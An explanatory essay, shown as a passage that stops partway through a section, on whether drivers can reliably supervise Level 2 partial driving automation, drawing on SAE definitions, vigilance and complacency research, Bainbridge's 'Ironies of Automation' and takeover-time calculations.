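# Can people reliably supervise automation that needs them ready at every moment? Level 2 driving and the limits of the human in the loop

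## What a Level 2 system asks of its driver

Level 2 driving automation, or partial driving automation, steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible for handling every hazard. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and the hands-free motorway systems from Ford, General Motors and BMW. Level 2 is the highest level of automation available to most car buyers.

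In one minute of Level 2 driving on a motorway at 110 kilometres an hour, in light traffic and dry weather, the car covers about 1.8 kilometres. A camera tracks the lane markings and the system steers between them. Radar or cameras measure the gap to the van ahead, and the car slows when the van does. When a lorry joins from a slip road, the car makes room. The driver moves neither hand nor foot, but still has to look past the van for a stopped vehicle or a lost load, judge whether low sun or roadworks will disrupt the system, and stay ready to brake or steer without any prompt. In nearly every such minute, this work turns out to have been unnecessary.

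### Who does what at each level

Carmakers and regulators mostly divide the work of driving using the terms in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a worldwide association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. Its central term, the dynamic driving task, covers what a driver does from moment to moment, but not choosing a destination or route. The task has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings (detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response), carrying out that response, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. SAE calls the monitoring and the response together "object and event detection and response", and most of the difficulty with Level 2 lies in these two parts.

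A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to work, such as kinds of road, speeds, weather, light and visible lane markings. SAE sorts systems by which parts of the driving task they perform, who takes over when they cannot continue, and whether an ODD limits them.

| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to hazards | Taking over when the system cannot continue | ODD |
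|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, usually on request | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
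| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE International revised its *Taxonomy and Definitions* in September 2026 and gave the levels plainer descriptions. The revised standard describes Level 2 as support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary", and Level 3 as automated driving in which a human must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. A Level 4 or 5 system that cannot continue will itself bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

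Levels 2 and 3 differ in who must detect and respond to hazards. A Level 2 system detects a good deal, including the vehicle it is following, but SAE International expects some events that the system can neither recognise nor respond to, and it makes the driver responsible for those. An owner's manual may describe them in general terms, but on the road the driver can only find them by watching everything. At Level 3 the system has to handle every hazard within its operational design domain (ODD), and the person need not supervise it.

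Level 3 systems also monitor whether they are within their operational design domain and operate only inside it. The SAE standard does not require this of Level 2 systems, so the driver must also decide when the road and weather suit the system. The standard's definition of a system failure excludes temporary lapses caused by the inherent design limits of a Level 1 or 2 system. A Level 2 car can therefore run into a stopped lorry without warning while every component is working to specification. For the driver, this is still a silent failure, meaning an error the system makes without alerting the person supervising it.

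According to SAE, a system's maker assigns its level based on design intent, and no practical set of tests could establish that level. SAE treats human roles the same way, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. The levels specify who is responsible for each task, but other evidence is needed to determine whether people can perform their tasks.

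### "Level 2+" and other labels

Carmakers also use the labels "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which are not in the standard. They usually mean a system that can do more, such as hands-free driving, automatic lane changes or operation on city streets. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) gives the example of BMW's current system, which drives on motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour with the driver's hands off the wheel, changes lanes and recognises traffic lights in town. The driver has the same duty as in a plain Level 2 car and must watch the road even with hands off the wheel.

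SAE rejects fractional levels, arguing that a "2.5" would blur the division of roles that the levels exist to define. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that carmakers in China advertised "L2.9 smart driving" until the government issued a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems. A driver using an "L2.9" system has as much responsibility for hazards as one using any other Level 2 system, though the number suggests that little of the job is left. S&P Global's analysts expect Level 2+ to become the mainstream form of driving automation by 2030, partly because liability stays with the driver, so the difference between what such labels suggest and what the driver is responsible for will matter to more people.

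### Readiness, approval and the loop

The driver of a Level 2 system must always be ready to notice a failure without being told and intervene at once. The driver can still glance away from the road. SAE points out that drivers of ordinary cars also do this to read a sign or tune a radio, and still monitor the road well enough to drive. But the driver must look back often enough, and with enough understanding, to catch what the system has missed.

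Level 3 requires on-request readiness, which means the person must take over within a stated time after a takeover request (the system's signal to resume control). SAE calls the necessary state of mind receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it. The person in a Level 3 car may therefore attend to something else, provided they will still notice a takeover request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one.

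Level 2 and Level 3 are not fully separate, because SAE also expects the Level 3 user to react to "evident" vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre, even if the system gives no alert. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, objects to this in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021). He observes that people already drive with smoke pouring from the engine or a flat tyre and fail to notice, and that someone absorbed in a film is likely to do worse. On this reading, Level 3 still requires some constant readiness from a person whom the maker has told not to watch.

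Approving an action before it happens differs from being constantly ready to intervene. BMW's system proposes a lane change and the driver confirms it with a glance. If the driver is daydreaming, the car stays in its lane, so inattention delays it by a few seconds. When the driver must be ready to intervene at any moment, inattention lets the car continue what it was doing, even if that is a mistake. One car can contain both arrangements. Current rules in many countries also permit the system to initiate lane changes itself, so the driver has to stop any that are unwanted.

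Engineers and military planners describe these arrangements in terms of a control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop performs a step the cycle can't finish without, such as steering an ordinary car or approving a lane change. A person on the loop watches the cycle run on its own and can override it. A person out of the loop has no part in it or has lost track of it. By these definitions, a Level 2 driver is on the loop for steering and speed, and has to enter it at once when the system misses a hazard. People also use "human in the loop" more loosely, for all supervised automation.

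A Level 2 driver may drift from supervising the system to being out of the loop without any signal from the car. *Unsafe At Any Level*, a viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM* by researchers who study how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, attributes this to what it calls leftover allocation. Designers automate whatever the technology permits and assume that the human will do the rest. At Level 2, the driver is left to supervise the machine, judge when it has reached its limits, and take over the entire task immediately. The paper compares the driver to a member of a two-person team who has never seen the instructions, must finish the assignment without notice if the partner stops, and takes all the blame if it goes wrong. It describes the result as people who are notionally "in-the-loop" and practically "out-of-the-loop".

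### The argument against relying on the driver

Put as numbered premises, the case runs as follows.

1. The system fails rarely, and sometimes silently.
2. People watch badly for rare failures, and worse as the failures get rarer.
3. When a failure comes, the time left is often shorter than an inattentive person needs.
4. No practical design restores enough attention.

Designers therefore cannot rely on the driver to keep the system's errors from becoming crashes.

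Each premise rules out a way around the problem. If failures were frequent, drivers would have a reason to stay alert. If the system warned of every failure in good time, they could do something else until the alarm sounded. If failures unfolded slowly, an inattentive driver could catch up. And if some device kept people attentive without unacceptable drawbacks, the human weakness described in the second premise would still exist but would do no harm.

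The design researcher Donald Norman (2016) argues that the most dangerous stage between manual and full automation is the one at which the job is mostly automated. He writes that partial automation lulls drivers into a false sense of security, and that people are especially bad at staying vigilant through long periods in which nobody needs their help. His article summarizes a paper of the same title, *The challenges of partially automated driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016), which he wrote with Stephen Casner of NASA and Edwin Hutchins of the University of California San Diego when manufacturers were already selling partially automated cars and competing to automate more. Norman had made the same argument about automation in 1990, and he traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983).

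Norman cites road statistics to support his claim that failures are rare. In 2014 Americans drove almost 3 trillion miles, and roughly one person died for every 100 million miles. That was more than 33,000 deaths in total, but any one driver would hardly ever be called on to help. For the third premise, he calculates that a car going 60 miles an hour covers about 90 feet in a second. He estimates that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening, and in ten seconds the car travels about 900 feet. Airline pilots, who are far better trained, can take minutes to diagnose a problem, but at cruising altitude they have that much time. Norman concludes that the legal demand that drivers stand ready to take over is "a very misguided requirement".

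The ten-second figure includes the time to notice and to understand, and a driver who is already watching the brake lights ahead can respond much sooner. The figure applies to drivers whose attention has already lapsed, so the third premise depends on the second.

The paper also used a mistaken example, describing the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show in Habsheim, France, as a struggle for control between the crew and the automation. John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees. Norman published a correction and an apology but maintained that the conclusions did not depend on the example. He is right, since none of the four premises relies on it.

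A recent crash shows how the premises can combine. City News Service reports that in October 2025 a Changan car with its driver assistance engaged hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. The system had not detected the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Official investigators named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. As a finding about the driver's duty, this is consistent with the Level 2 division of roles. A proponent of the argument would reply that drivers should be expected to over-rely on a system that nearly always works.

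### Two claims the argument does not establish

The conclusion about the driver as a barrier does not imply that Level 2 is more dangerous than unaided driving. Let *f* be the number of failures per mile that need intervention, and *m* the miss rate, the share of those failures that the driver does not catch in time. Uncaught failures then occur at a rate of *f* × *m* per mile. Under the second premise, *m* rises as *f* falls, but the premise does not establish which changes faster, so the rate of uncaught failures could rise or fall.

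Suppose, with invented figures, that a system fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one failure in 100. One failure then goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If an improved system fails once every 100,000 miles, but its driver has grown bored and misses half the failures, one goes uncaught every 200,000 miles. The driver is fifty times as likely to miss a failure, but uncaught failures are half as frequent. They would become more frequent if the miss rate rose by a larger factor than the failure rate fell.

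Only crash data can settle whether Level 2 driving is safer than unaided driving. The product *f* × *m* is not enough, because many uncaught failures end without a crash, and a system that holds its lane will save some drivers who would have drifted off the road unaided. But one death per 100 million miles is a hard standard for any system to match.

It is also an overstatement to say that no future design could work. People who accept the other premises most often leave open the fourth, which concerns practical designs. Koopman agrees that people supervise automation poorly, and adds that they get worse at it as the automation improves. He concludes that a safe Level 2 car needs driver monitoring that actually keeps the driver attentive, whereas SAE's standard treats driver monitoring as useful but optional. In 2021 he thought that eye tracking might achieve this, but that the evidence from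 large-scale use was not yet available. Norman attributed the problem to something a designer can change when he blamed "inappropriate feedback and interaction, not 'over-automation'" in the title of his 1990 paper. His co-authors Casner and Hutchins have also looked to the driver. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019), they worked towards minimum training standards for people who use partially automated cars, which would have had little point if they had thought the driver's role could never be made to work.

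## Vigilance and complacency in people who watch machines

The argument's second premise is that people are bad at watching for rare failures, and get worse as the failures get rarer. One reason is the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection the longer someone keeps watch. A driver who would have spotted a stopped lorry in the fifth minute of a trip can miss it in the fiftieth. Another reason is automation complacency, in which a driver learns that the system usually works and turns to a phone or to thoughts of work. This can happen to a well-rested driver in the first minute of a trip. A rest break should help with a vigilance decrement, but it will do little for a driver who has stopped expecting the system to fail.

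### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed more signals the longer they kept watch. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* credits the psychologist Norman Mackworth with the first systematic study of the problem. He simplified the radar screen to a laboratory "clock test", which he reported in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and the observer had to respond when it occasionally took a double step. The session lasted two hours.

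After half an hour, the observers' detection of double steps had fallen by about 10 per cent, and it kept falling more slowly for the rest of the session. Mackworth also found that a telephone call midway through a watch temporarily restored detection, so tired eyes cannot fully explain the decline.

Later experimenters found the same decline in many other tasks, with sounds as well as sights. In these experiments, people usually monitor repetitive stimuli for 40 minutes to several hours. As their vigilance declines, they respond more slowly and miss more signals, according to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*. Slow responses matter more on a motorway than at a dial, because a driver who notices a stopped lorry a second late may be unable to avoid it.

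Detection in Mackworth's experiment fell by about a tenth, less than the study's reputation suggests, and his observers still caught most of the double steps late in the session. The finding was important because the decline began so soon, in people who had nothing to do but watch.

One simulator experiment resembled Level 2 driving more closely. Participants sat in a partially automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards the automation might fail to handle. They got worse at detecting hazards as the drive went on, and they also did worse when the experimenters made monitoring harder by varying where hazards could appear and how often events occurred. They reported high workload and stress, even though the car steered itself.

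### Why detection declines

Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines over time. In the predominant account, attention is a limited resource that demanding tasks use up faster than it recovers. Watching for a faint or ambiguous signal is demanding even when the signal is rare. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites experiments in which harder tasks produced larger decrements, and evidence that lack of sleep makes the effect worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which accuracy fell further over time when participants also had to remember locations. If depletion is the cause, a Level 2 driver should do worst after a long spell in dense traffic, with many vehicles to track, and should recover after a break but not after a stern warning.

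Other psychologists think the task is too easy. According to mindlessness theory, monotony leads people to respond automatically, without paying attention. Mind-wandering theory holds that attention stays active but moves to other things, such as tomorrow's meeting. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* explains that in both theories, people withdraw attention from an unrewarding task rather than run out of it. If so, supervising the car should be more dangerous on an empty road than on a busy one, and almost anything that makes the task more interesting should help.

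Other theories focus on what people give up by staying on a dull task. In the opportunity-cost model, this is whatever else the mind could be doing, and the sacrifice becomes harder to justify as the minutes pass. *A review of visual sustained attention* discusses this model alongside the resource-control model, which combines elements of the others. In the resource-control model, people lose the executive control that keeps attention on the task, and more of their attention goes to mind-wandering. For driving, the opportunity-cost model implies that a phone within reach is a problem even for a driver who is wide awake, and that a good enough reason to watch should hold attention for longer.

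Some of the evidence favours motivation as an explanation. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that expecting money can reduce the decline in vigilance. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that giving people periodic feedback on their performance also reduced it, by an amount that depended on their cognitive ability. Depletion alone doesn't easily explain these results or the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, since neither money nor a conversation gives the watcher a rest. Boredom alone doesn't fit either, because the people in the simulated car did worse when they had more to watch. More than one of these processes probably contributes, in proportions that vary with the road.

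All these theories predict some decline in a Level 2 driver's vigilance, so the second premise does not depend on which theory is right. That question matters more for choosing remedies. If feedback helps, for example, ordinary Level 2 drivers get little of it, because ten minutes of driving nearly always end the same way whether they watch carefully or daydream.

### Hancock's objection

*In Search of Vigilance*, by the psychologist Peter Hancock (2013), argues that researchers have mistaken the vigilance decrement, a product of their own tasks, for a natural limit on human capacity. They have people monitor something that gives them no reason to keep paying attention, then record a loss of ability when attention drops. Hancock would rather call this an "invigilant" increment, a growing unwillingness to do what the task enforces. He describes such phenomena as iatrogenic, the medical term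 for illness caused by treatment. He also suggests that vigilance may be one case of a wider tendency for new technical environments to create new psychological phenomena.

The size of the decrement depends heavily on the task. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* cites a substantial literature showing this, and researchers have long used a taxonomy of vigilance tasks to predict when a decline will begin and how steep it will be. No single curve, including Mackworth's, can describe every vigilance task, so a claim such as "people can concentrate for only thirty minutes" has little support.

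For Level 2, though, Hancock's argument mainly shifts responsibility from the driver to the designer. Constant readiness is an enforced monitoring task in which drivers have nothing to do for long stretches of road. If the design of such tasks produces inattention, Level 2 drivers will still miss things. Hancock considers the problem real, and in *On The Nature Of Vigilance* (2017) he expects sustained attention to matter more as automation spreads. His view is most useful against the fourth premise, that no practical design restores enough attention, because a different design may reduce a problem that design created.

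### Rare targets

Making targets rarer causes people to miss a larger share of them, apart from any effect of time on watch. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in visual-search experiments, in which participants look through a series of images, such as artificial X-rays of luggage, and decide whether each contains a target.

People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when targets appear in 10 per cent of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The same paper gives miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners.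 The figures for these professionals don't isolate the effect of rarity, since a small tumour or a well-hidden weapon is hard to see however often it occurs.

People appear to search differently when they expect to find nothing. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes two likely mechanisms: searchers demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, and they stop looking sooner. A driver doing the same would mistake an odd shape in the lane for a shadow, or look back at the dashboard before properly checking the road.

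Experimenters have found that people also miss rare road hazards more often than common ones, both in a driving simulator and in laboratory tasks. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that this happens even when the hazards are highly dangerous. It was not obvious that the effect would carry over to driving. A suitcase image stays on the screen until the screener moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, whereas a road scene changes from moment to moment and a mistake has immediate consequences. The effect also tends to be larger at very low prevalence, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, and on real roads a failure that requires the driver to intervene is far rarer than a target that appears in one image in a hundred.

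These results are the best support for the second half of the premise, that people watch less well as failures get rarer. They also show that the number of misses can fall even as the miss rate rises. In the baggage experiment, targets became fifty times rarer and the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number of missed targets per thousand images fell by 92 per cent. The miss rate also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so if a driver already misses half of all failures, any improvement that more than halves the number of failures will reduce the number missed.

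Researchers have had little success in removing the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one team, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of trials with many targets and telling participants how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise calls the effect stubborn. In a car, an equivalent burst of frequent failures would be dangerous unless it was simulated.

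### Complacency in a flight simulation

The clock test gave people no automation to trust, but the experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) did. Forty people ran a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered to follow a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

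The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied. Both groups had watched for the same length of time while doing the same manual tasks, so a vigilance decrement cannot explain the difference. The experimenters concluded that the machine's steady performance had made people complacent.

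When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. This is the biggest difficulty in applying the experiment to Level 2, because a driver who obeys the rules has only one task, watching the road, and might be expected to do it well, at least for half an hour. But automation frees drivers' hands and some of their attention, so they can take on other tasks. Using a phone, talking to a passenger or eating can then compete with monitoring, as tracking and fuel management did in the simulation.

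Ordinary training may not help much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Varying the machine's reliability did help in the simulation, but a carmaker can hardly make a system periodically less reliable to keep drivers alert.

### Whether it is rational to check less

Some researchers reject the word complacency because looking less often at something that rarely fails can be a sensible use of attention. A pilot who stared at the most reliable instrument in the cockpit would have less time for the others. A person should therefore be called complacent only if they check less often than the system's real failure rate warrants. To show complacency, an experimenter needs a standard for how much checking would have been right, and a count of missed failures does not provide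 one.

The objection has some force for driving, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a glance at the road helps only in the two seconds after a failure. If the system fails once in 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, a single glance has a chance of about 1 in 180,000 of catching a failure. If engineers improve the system until it fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance drops to 1 in 18 million, while the glance takes as much effort as before.

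Glances more than two seconds apart all have the same small value, so if one is not worth the effort, none is. A driver who reasoned this way would stop checking altogether once the automation failed rarely enough. Because the driver's own life is at stake, the failure rate might have to be very low before they stopped. But the driver is likely to misjudge a risk they have never seen happen, and other road users would bear some of the harm.

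The flight simulation suggests that people don't decide how closely to check automation from its failure rate alone. Constant reliability was associated with worse detection of failures than variable reliability, even though some participants in the constant condition had a routine that was consistently poor, and so had the most reason to watch it closely. Consistent performance, as well as good performance, seems to have made people less vigilant.

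Whether drivers are being rational when they miss a failure affects how much they deserve blame more than how many failures they catch. A failure that a driver misses for sensible reasons can still kill someone, so a manufacturer that relies on the driver as a safeguard has to plan for misses either way.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A driver who notices a failure still has to take over, and Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes people worse at this too. She wrote mainly about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She found it ironic that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be.

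She begins with designers, who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. They also leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. The critics who describe the Level 2 driver's job as "leftover allocation" are repeating this complaint.

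Operators also lose skills they don't practise. An experienced operator can change a process setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, an expert may have become a novice again. On taking over, they may set the process oscillating and be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the plant or in their last correction. People also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

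Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge asked her readers to think of a subject they had passed an exam in at school and had not thought about since. Operators need knowledge of the process to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault. They acquire it by controlling the process and seeing the results, which people who only monitor seldom do. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

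It is uncertain how far this applies to cars, because steering and braking are simpler than running a chemical process, and many owners of Level 2 cars still drive manually for part of every trip. Bainbridge's point about generations may matter more, since a person who learns to drive with the system on will have no earlier skill to fall back on.

Her next irony concerns knowledge of the present situation. Operators who control a plant by hand gradually build up predictions and decisions about what it is doing. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly from automation must act with much less of this knowledge. A driver, for example, might need to know that a motorcycle has been in the blind spot for the last minute, which nobody can learn from a single look at the road ahead.

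Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concludes that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that alarms must do it instead. Mackworth's figures do not support so strong a statement, since his observers' performance declined after half an hour but they still detected signals. She then asks who will notice when the alarm fails, which is harder to answer. She adds that making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

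Bainbridge calls it a "more serious irony" that the operator is asked to check an automatic system that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. A computer may weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can follow. The operator can then judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and may be unable to judge even that. This is less of a problem for Level 2, because a driver can see a stopped lorry without knowing how the car's software works, but it arises when the car brakes or changes lanes for a reason the driver can't make out.

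Bainbridge also noticed that automation can hide faults from the person meant to find them. A controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault conceals the trend until the fault is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A Level 2 system that misreads a lane marking and keeps steering steadily along it hides its failure from the driver.

The job that remains is, in her account, one of the worst kinds, because it is very boring and very responsible but gives people no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one automated plant she knew of, the night operators turned off the automation and ran the process by hand unless managers stayed on site. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Nobody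 can rehearse a fault that the designers have not foreseen. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, and that a plant should stop itself if stopping is cheap and simple. She argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, because the operator cannot be relied on to deal with them. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A Level 2 car on a motorway breaks this rule whenever it relies on the driver to handle a sudden hazard.

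Bainbridge's list contains few successes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), by contrast, criticises the tendency in human-factors work to treat variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, and argues that the field's usual solutions would seldom work without that variability. Drivers do rescue Level 2 systems from situations that no designer planned for. Counting only the failures that supervisors miss makes them look worse than useless, even if they catch half of all failures.

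### More automation and worse recovery

Bainbridge argued from examples and a few early studies. By 2014, researchers had run enough experiments to test one of her claims, that people recover less well from a failure when the automation had been doing more. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend the main evidence for it, a meta-analysis led by Onnasch that covered 18 experiments.

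Each of these experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked these degrees by how much of the work the machine did and how far its help extended from gathering information towards taking action. At the low end, a machine gathers or interprets information. Further along, it chooses an action and then carries it out. The team then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and several measures of performance.

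| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person resumes the task | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing. The team included failures to notice the automation's mistakes in this category, so this result bears more directly on silent failures than the other two. It is also the weakest of the three, because four of the 11 experiments found no effect and two found that awareness improved with more automation.

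People seemed to recover much less well from a breakdown when the machine had been choosing what to do rather than only interpreting information. In experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between the degree of automation and recovery was −0.90, but only two of those experiments measured recovery, so the figure is very uncertain. A Level 2 system goes well beyond interpreting information, since it chooses and carries out changes in steering and speed. The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students, and the method recorded whether a difference was statistically significant but not how large it was.

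Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for this trade-off among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness rose with more automation. The researchers also did not observe the expected effects on workload or on performance in a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers cannot safely predict how people will perform in them from experiments on simple tasks.

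In their reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object that the failure was in the plant and not in the automation, which was a computerised aid that guided the crews through procedures. A valve did not close, but the aid kept working, and one would expect a better aid that is still working to help a crew deal with a faulty valve. The measure of situation awareness also tested whether operators knew which readings were important, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns whether they know the current readings. There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did change in the predicted direction.

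The objection about the valve is persuasive. The nuclear experiment therefore provides little evidence about silent failures of automation, but it doesn't support the lumberjack effect either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about licensed crews, their finding should give carmakers little reassurance, because drivers have much less training than nuclear operators and don't work in teams or follow set procedures.

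### From the laboratory to the driver's seat

Laboratory vigilance tasks differ from driving in ways that could make drivers look better or worse than they are. The double step of Mackworth's pointer is brief and means nothing to the observer, whereas a stopped lorry stays in view, looks larger as the car approaches, and matters to the driver. In most laboratory experiments the automation also fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. A driver can learn that the car's automation works poorly in roadworks or low sun, and can save their attention for those conditions.

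de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, found signs of both strength and weakness. Their participants drove with automation that sometimes failed, and they responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or the car in front braking. They often did not react at all to a failure of the automation while their own car was moving slowly. How conspicuous a failure is may therefore matter as much as how long the driver has been watching. This is bad news for Level 2, whose silent failures may begin with nothing more noticeable than the car not slowing down.

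Other differences suggest that laboratory experiments overestimate how vigilant drivers will be. Volunteers know that someone is testing them and that signals will come, usually several in a session, whereas a Level 2 driver may go months without one. Experiments last for hours, but a driver's trust in a car can grow over years, and no experimenter stops the driver from using a phone.

This evidence supports a qualified version of the second premise. People who supervise an automated system miss a larger share of its failures as the failures become rarer, especially when a failure is hard to notice and something else competes for their attention. The evidence does not show that people are incapable of monitoring a system, or that their attention fails after a fixed time. The laboratory miss rates also cannot be used as estimates of how often drivers miss failures. Estimating that requires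 following people in their own cars for months, on roads where almost nothing goes wrong.

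## The time a driver needs to notice, understand and act

Suppose a Level 2 car on a motorway fails to detect a stopped vehicle in its lane while the driver is reading a message. The driver can still prevent a crash by looking up, working out what is happening and braking in time. The argument's third premise is that drivers often have too little time to do this. Whether that is true depends on how long an inattentive driver takes to intervene and how far ahead the hazard becomes recognisable.

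### The steps of an intervention

An intervention has six steps, which can overlap. For example, a driver can move a foot to the brake while still working out what is wrong. A takeover request helps with some of these steps. A Level 3 system must normally give one, but a Level 2 system doesn't have to.

| Step | After a takeover request | In a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Looking back at the road | A sound or vibration prompts the driver | The driver looks up by habit or by chance |
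| Noticing that something is wrong | The request supplies this | The driver has to see it on the road or feel it in the car's motion |
| Understanding what is wrong | The driver has to work it out | The driver has to work it out, and also realise that the car will not deal with it |
| Choosing a response | The driver knows they must act, but not whether to brake or steer | The driver has to decide whether to act as well as how |
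| Carrying it out | Hands and feet return to the controls | The same, sometimes against the system's own steering |
| Steadying the car | The driver regains a feel for the steering | The same |

Even noticing takes longer than it might seem. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which drivers directed 41.2 per cent of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75.4 per cent when they drove themselves. After a takeover request, the share of gaze on the instruments rose to 40 per cent.

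In a silent failure, the car's path may be the only sign that anything is wrong. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers recorded cars driving with Volkswagen's and Tesla's systems on a winding country road. They used the recordings to program a simulated car that leaves its lane in a bend and enters the oncoming lane. A driver watching the road has to distinguish the start of such a drift from an ordinary wide line through the bend.

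The last step matters because where drivers look normally guides how they steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this link breaks down when the car steers. It cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment in which people looked further ahead when the steering was automatic. But after taking over, they swerved further to the side and came closer in time to a collision than people who had been steering all along.

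### The distance covered at 70 miles an hour

A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers 31.3 metres a second. Braking hard on a dry road, at an assumed 7 metres per second squared, it takes 70 metres to stop. The car therefore travels 133 metres in total if the driver starts braking after two seconds, 226 metres if the driver takes five seconds, and 383 metres if the driver takes ten.

A driver can usually see a vehicle long before they can tell that it has stopped. From behind, a stationary car looks much like a moving one, except for how fast its image grows. At 300 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about a third of a degree, and its image widens by 0.04 degrees over the next second. At 100 metres, it spans one degree and widens by almost half a degree in the next second, nearly twelve times as much.

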